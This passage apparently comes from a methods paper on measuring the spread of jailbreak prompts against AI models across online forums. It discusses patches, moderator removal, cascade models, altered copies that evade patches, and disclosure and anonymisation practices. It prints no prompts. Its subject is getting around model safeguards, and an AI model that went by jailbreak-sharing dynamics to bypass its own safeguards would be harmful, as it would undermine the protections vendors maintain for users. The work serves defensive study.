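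The tests also need a rule for partial answers. In *PrompTrend*'s results, 45% of responses were neither a clear refusal nor a clear success, so whether a prompt seems to work could depend on the rule. In the game, some attacks got a reply that began with the winning phrase but did not count as a win. Players reused only 1.0% of these attacks, about the same rate as for plain failures, which is a reason to count partial answers as failures when predicting sharing. However, the game gave no reward for a near miss, while a jailbreak user may be happy with a partial answer.

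### Comparing prompts before and after an intervention

The simplest comparison is between posts that moderators have removed and similar posts that they will remove later. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) used this design on X to test whether a corrective note makes an author lose followers. It compared authors whose posts had just received a note with authors whose posts would receive one later, from a week before the note to two weeks after. Follower growth did not differ significantly between the two groups before the notes appeared, which makes the comparison more credible. The notes did not noticeably reduce follower growth.

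Moderators may remove the most blatant or popular jailbreak posts first, which could bias the estimate of what removal does. To reduce this problem, an analyst could look for delays that have nothing to do with the prompt, such as when a report arrives while the moderators are asleep, and compare only posts that had been growing at the same rate. The analyst could also run a placebo test. Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did and, as expected, found no effect during that hour. If sharing of jailbreak posts seemed to fall before their removal, something other than the removal would be responsible.

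A patch affects all of the model's users at once, so no group of them can serve as a comparison. But the analyst can compare the prompts that stop working on the day of a patch with those that don't. The daily tests would show which prompts still work.

People who lose one prompt may switch to another, which distorts the comparison. Suppose weekly shares of the blocked prompts fall from 100 to 40, while shares of the working prompts rise from 100 to 130 because people switched. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimate of 90 prevented shares of the blocked prompts. The true number is 60, and total sharing fell by only 30. The same problem arises when a platform bans one forum and its members move to the analyst's comparison forum.

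Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*, offers a method for this situation. The researcher specifies how a change in one place can affect others, then compares places with the same exposure to changes elsewhere, which separates the effect of a place's own change from the spillover. Tagawa applies the method to the opening of community health centres and estimates their total effect using counties that had no centre within 75 miles as the comparison group. For a forum ban, the comparison group would be forums that share almost no members with the banned one. If the researcher gets the spillover pattern wrong, the estimates will be wrong too.

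Spillovers can also hide an effect. If a platform tries faster removal on a random half of its accounts, the other half will also see fewer copies, because some of their copies would have come from the first half. The difference between the halves then understates what faster removal everywhere would achieve. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects*, correct for this in experiments on sharing features. They count the shared views that come directly from people who found an item on their own, then apply the 1/(1 − m) formula by dividing that count by 1 minus the average number of further views that each shared view leads to.

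In a live test of a new sharing interface on a large social network, the simple comparison found a statistically insignificant increase of 0.29%. The corrected estimate was 0.55%, which was significant. The correction requires cascades that die out, so it could work for a patched prompt but not for one whose spread is still accelerating. It also needs parent links, which platforms record for their own share buttons but not for copied and pasted text.

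The most direct test of the combined estimate would compare patched prompts on forums that remove posts quickly with patched prompts on forums that remove them slowly. Altered copies should often restart the spread on the slow forums and rarely on the fast ones. If the true restart rates were roughly 77% and zero, ten prompts from each group of forums would be enough to show the difference. The main complication is that altered copies from the slow forums would keep arriving on the fast ones, so the analyst should measure how far each copy spreads after it arrives.

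Before collecting any jailbreak data, a team could practise on records of other moderation decisions. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) is a dataset of such decisions, with data from before and after each one.

### Predicted and observed cascade sizes

The analyst can estimate the inputs from half of the prompts and use them to predict cascade sizes for the other half. Gomez and colleagues give the standard result for chains that are certain to die out. The probability that a chain has exactly j sharers is

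(1/j) × (probability that j sharers produce j − 1 new sharers in total).

The total is j − 1 because everyone in the chain except the first sharer got the prompt from somebody else in it.

Average chain size is a poor check when m is close to 1. In the example with immediate removal, chains of altered copies average 57 sharers, with a standard deviation of about 580. Estimating that average with a standard error of 10% would take more than 10,000 chains. For the patched original, which averages 2.5 sharers per chain, about 150 chains would be enough for the same precision.

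The share of chains that end with the first sharer is more useful for telling whether reports are limiting the spread. It should be about 50% if reports hold m at 0.98, compared with about 37% if m is 0.98 only because fewer people want to share. Around 120 complete chains would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases. Uneven reach also produces many chains with a single sharer, so the prediction has to use the measured audience sizes.

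A model can also produce one correct number from incorrect inputs, such as the right m from the wrong p and k. Verdolotti (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, therefore checks a moderation simulation against real data on how active users are, when they post, what they post and what moderation achieves, all at once. Checks on a model of sharing chains should include audience size, the time between generations and the fraction of sharers with no successors.

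Several results would count against the model:

- The daily tests show that a prompt has stopped working, but people share it as much as before. The m of 0.6 would then be wrong, even if the patch had ended nearly all use.
- Posts that moderators remove early lead to as many new sharers as similar posts that stay up. People would then be getting the prompt somewhere else.
- Without any patch or change in moderation, the number of new sharers per sharer rises or falls steadily from one generation to the next.
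- Altered copies escape as often when 100 people are sharing a prompt as when 1,000 are. This would suggest that a few skilled people produce them, and the escape formula would overstate the benefit of an early patch.

### Keeping prompts and users safe

None of these tests requires anyone to post a jailbreak prompt. The platform can compare texts on its own computers and give the analyst only a number for each group of similar prompts. Whoever runs the daily tests needs the full text, but can record only whether each attempt succeeded and delete the answers. Publications could sensibly follow Chen and colleagues' advice for security tools, which is to describe the technique without reproducing the whole text, or to wait until the defence has changed.

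*PrompTrend* replaced each source's name with a fixed code, so that the researchers could follow a person's posts without knowing who the person was. This is weak protection if an outsider can run a list of known usernames through the same procedure and look for matches. Generating the codes with a secret key held by the platform would prevent that. Exact posting times can also identify people, because anyone can look up who posted in a public forum at that minute. Publishing only cascade sizes and the number of sharers in each generation is safer. People who report prompts need the most protection, since other forum members may want to retaliate.

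Researchers who find a working prompt should tell the vendor, although this may bring forward the patch whose timing they are studying. *PrompTrend*'s policy was to notify vendors within 48 hours of finding any prompt that scored at least 80 out of 100 on its risk scale. The highest score in its collection was 47, so the policy apparently applied to none of the prompts. A stricter policy would be to report every prompt that still works and record the time of that report along with the times of all other reports. Researchers couldn't use those prompts to estimate how long vendors normally take to hear about a jailbreak, but they could still use them to study what happens to sharing after the patch.
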